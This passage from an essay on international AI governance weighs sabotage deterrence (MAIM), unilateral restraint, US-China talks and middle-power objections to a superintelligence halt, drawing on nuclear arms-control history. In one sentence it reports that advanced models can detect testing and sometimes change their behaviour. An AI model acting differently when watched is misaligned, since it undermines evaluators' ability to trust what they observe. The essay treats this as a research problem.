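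That reply is only partly convincing, because everyone notices a blackout. Events since have favoured Abecassis. METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and no government has publicly treated this as grounds for sabotage.

A rival's progress is also hard to observe from outside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagined American officials who see China stockpiling chips and order an attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough, as many failed to foresee DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a real bid in any year. If spies detect nine bids in ten and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years, only about 27 per cent of alarms are real, so a government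 that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not making a bid.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They are right, but a doctrine of early attack makes the consequences of a false alarm worse. Arnold described how each side might decide to strike because it expects the other to strike first. This is close to Schelling's "nervous world". Schelling offered that world as a warning, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to make it stable.

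Sabotage might not achieve much anyway. Abecassis noted that the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In exercises he had watched, people playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, added that governments might be afraid to carry out a threat of sabotage, since the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack.

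Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can slow the race without stopping a determined rival, if it makes the rival spend heavily on protection or choose less risky methods. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, classed MAIM as mutual slowdown rather than racing. But they warned that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would be left as a means of sabotage, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

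Many American analysts now recommend this kind of protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want a more resilient AI industry and no limit on the pace of progress. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would disperse and harden the data centres. His plan is closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is, because it tries to make a first strike useless. It depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. Hardening a data centre also does not protect it from the AI inside. Mazarr includes research on alignment and control in his idea of resilience, but his plan would not require companies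 to wait for the results.

The threat of sabotage makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations. Abecassis wanted red lines much earlier in development, at the chip factories or at large concentrations of computing power, where spies and inspectors have something to look for. A cap on training compute would be such a line, and both sides would have agreed in advance what crossing it meant.

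### Would one country's restraint move another?

Brown and Deutch's doubts about leading by example applied most strongly to Iran and North Korea, which feared American conventional forces more than American warheads. With AI, much of what each country fears is its rival's AI programme. American politicians and executives often cite China as the reason not to slow down, so real Chinese restraint would weaken their case. But governments and companies also want AI for profit and growth, and a rival's restraint would not weaken those motives and may even make racing more tempting.

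Roussel and colleagues found such a case in their full model. When one state has a large lead and fears a catastrophe, it may choose to pause, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and speeds up. They called this "Subversion". It arises only if the state behind worries less about losing control, so information that convinced it of the danger might achieve more than the leader's example.

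The clearest recent test came in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called in one weekend for slower development of frontier AI. Amodei also wanted to keep export controls on China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "confrontation and vicious competition". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that the state-run *Global Times* also dismissed Amodei's essay. President Trump was no more receptive, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

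Beijing's response would not have surprised Brown and Deutch, but it was a poor test of restraint, because nobody had yet slowed down and the proposal would have preserved the American lead.

Direct talks between the governments went better. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two countries held their first AI Dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, said afterwards that they needed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary added that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

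The Chinese government rejected an American executive's call to slow down but was willing to discuss restraints that both countries would adopt. This supports reciprocal agreement over unilateral example, as the 1995 NPT bargain did. But a reporting channel requires neither country to give anything up, and neither has accepted a limit on its models' capabilities.

Analysts disagree about how much China is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to get there first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people connected with the United States invented most of the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Critics of a moratorium note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports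 that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He also describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down.

If China is not yet racing, American restraint can do less to change China's behavior, and an American sprint could do more harm. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race will eventually persuade China to join one.

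They also recommend a way of setting an example to which Brown and Deutch's argument hardly applies. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. This did not require persuading Moscow to disarm, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. An American company that found a way to keep advanced AI under control could similarly share it with Chinese developers, who would have their own reasons to use it. But a method for making AI do what its developers want may also make it more useful, so sharing it could help a rival advance faster.

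### Would middle powers accept the leaders' advantage?

France built its own bomb because it did not want to depend on Washington, and several governments feel the same way about AI. In February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, most of it private. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars disagree on what makes a country a middle power. In AI, the term usually refers to advanced economies other than the United States and China, whose companies develop the leading models.

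These countries could object that a freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage. Under the MIRI draft, an American company could keep using a model it had trained with 10^26 operations, while a French company could never train one with more than a hundredth as many. The United States and China would also lead its Executive Council, and Scher and colleagues would keep the number of parties small so they could act quickly. Tertrais noticed that China, India and Pakistan treated nuclear reductions much as they treated cuts in carbon emissions, asking why they should stop growing when others had already grown. A government still building its first large data centres could ask the same about AI.

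But the rule itself would be more equal than the NPT, because it would forbid everyone to build a superintelligence, while the NPT lets five countries keep a weapon it forbids to all others. Tertrais also defended the NPT's inequality, arguing that most non-nuclear states gain from knowing that their neighbours will not get the bomb. Middle powers would gain in the same way from an AI agreement, since a superintelligence that escaped control in California or Beijing would endanger them too. They would have a fairer complaint about existing models. The leading AI countries could address this by guaranteeing access to those models, much as Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn wanted to guarantee reactor fuel to countries that gave up enrichment.

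Some middle powers also have more to bargain with than non-nuclear states did. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces a large share of those chips. Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage might join the council. France has less leverage because it buys its best AI chips from abroad, whereas it could build its bomb with its own scientists and factories. A coalition that controlled the chip supply could therefore limit French AI whether or not Paris agreed, which makes a French refusal less dangerous to an AI agreement than to nuclear zero. But limiting France this way would also reinforce the lesson it took from Suez, that it should not depend on other countries.

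### Must rivalry ease first, and could the goal do harm?

Glaser's paradox, that disarmament becomes possible only once it is hardly needed, is weaker for AI, because even two friendly countries could lose control of an AI that neither meant to use against the other. Better relations would reduce the danger of war over AI but would not remove the danger of losing control. They might make that danger easier to deal with, but fierce competition can persist without hostility between states, as it does among American companies.

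Waiting also does more harm with AI. While France waited for politics to improve, its bombs would stay much the same. At the rate METR measured, the tasks AI can complete would become about a hundred times longer over a two-year wait. But rivals have not always waited for better relations. Washington and Beijing began their dialogue while they were still quarrelling over chips, and the superpowers limited their missiles long before the Cold War ended.

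A halt in AI could drain expertise if companies earned less and cut their safety teams. Tertrais feared that the goal of zero would similarly drain expertise from nuclear forces. A halt could also leave researchers studying the wrong systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, a problem researchers could hardly have studied on much weaker models. Other dangers may appear only in models more capable than a halt would allow.

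Racing is bad for safety work too, since it takes away time and money and encourages secrecy. Governments could pay for safety research during a halt, and the MIRI draft gives them a reason to, because under its terms the halt can end only when that research succeeds. A ceiling that rises in steps would hinder safety work less than a halt, because researchers could study each new level before anyone went beyond it.

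The other French worry was false comfort, which applies more to the modest AI agreements of 2026 than it would to a halt. A government that has a hotline and a promise of "joint guardrails" can tell its voters that it is dealing with superintelligence while its companies build as fast as before. Complacency could also follow if the first very capable systems behave well. Rendall and colleagues expect that governments and companies may then conclude the problem is solved, just as decades without nuclear war have persuaded people that deterrence will never fail.
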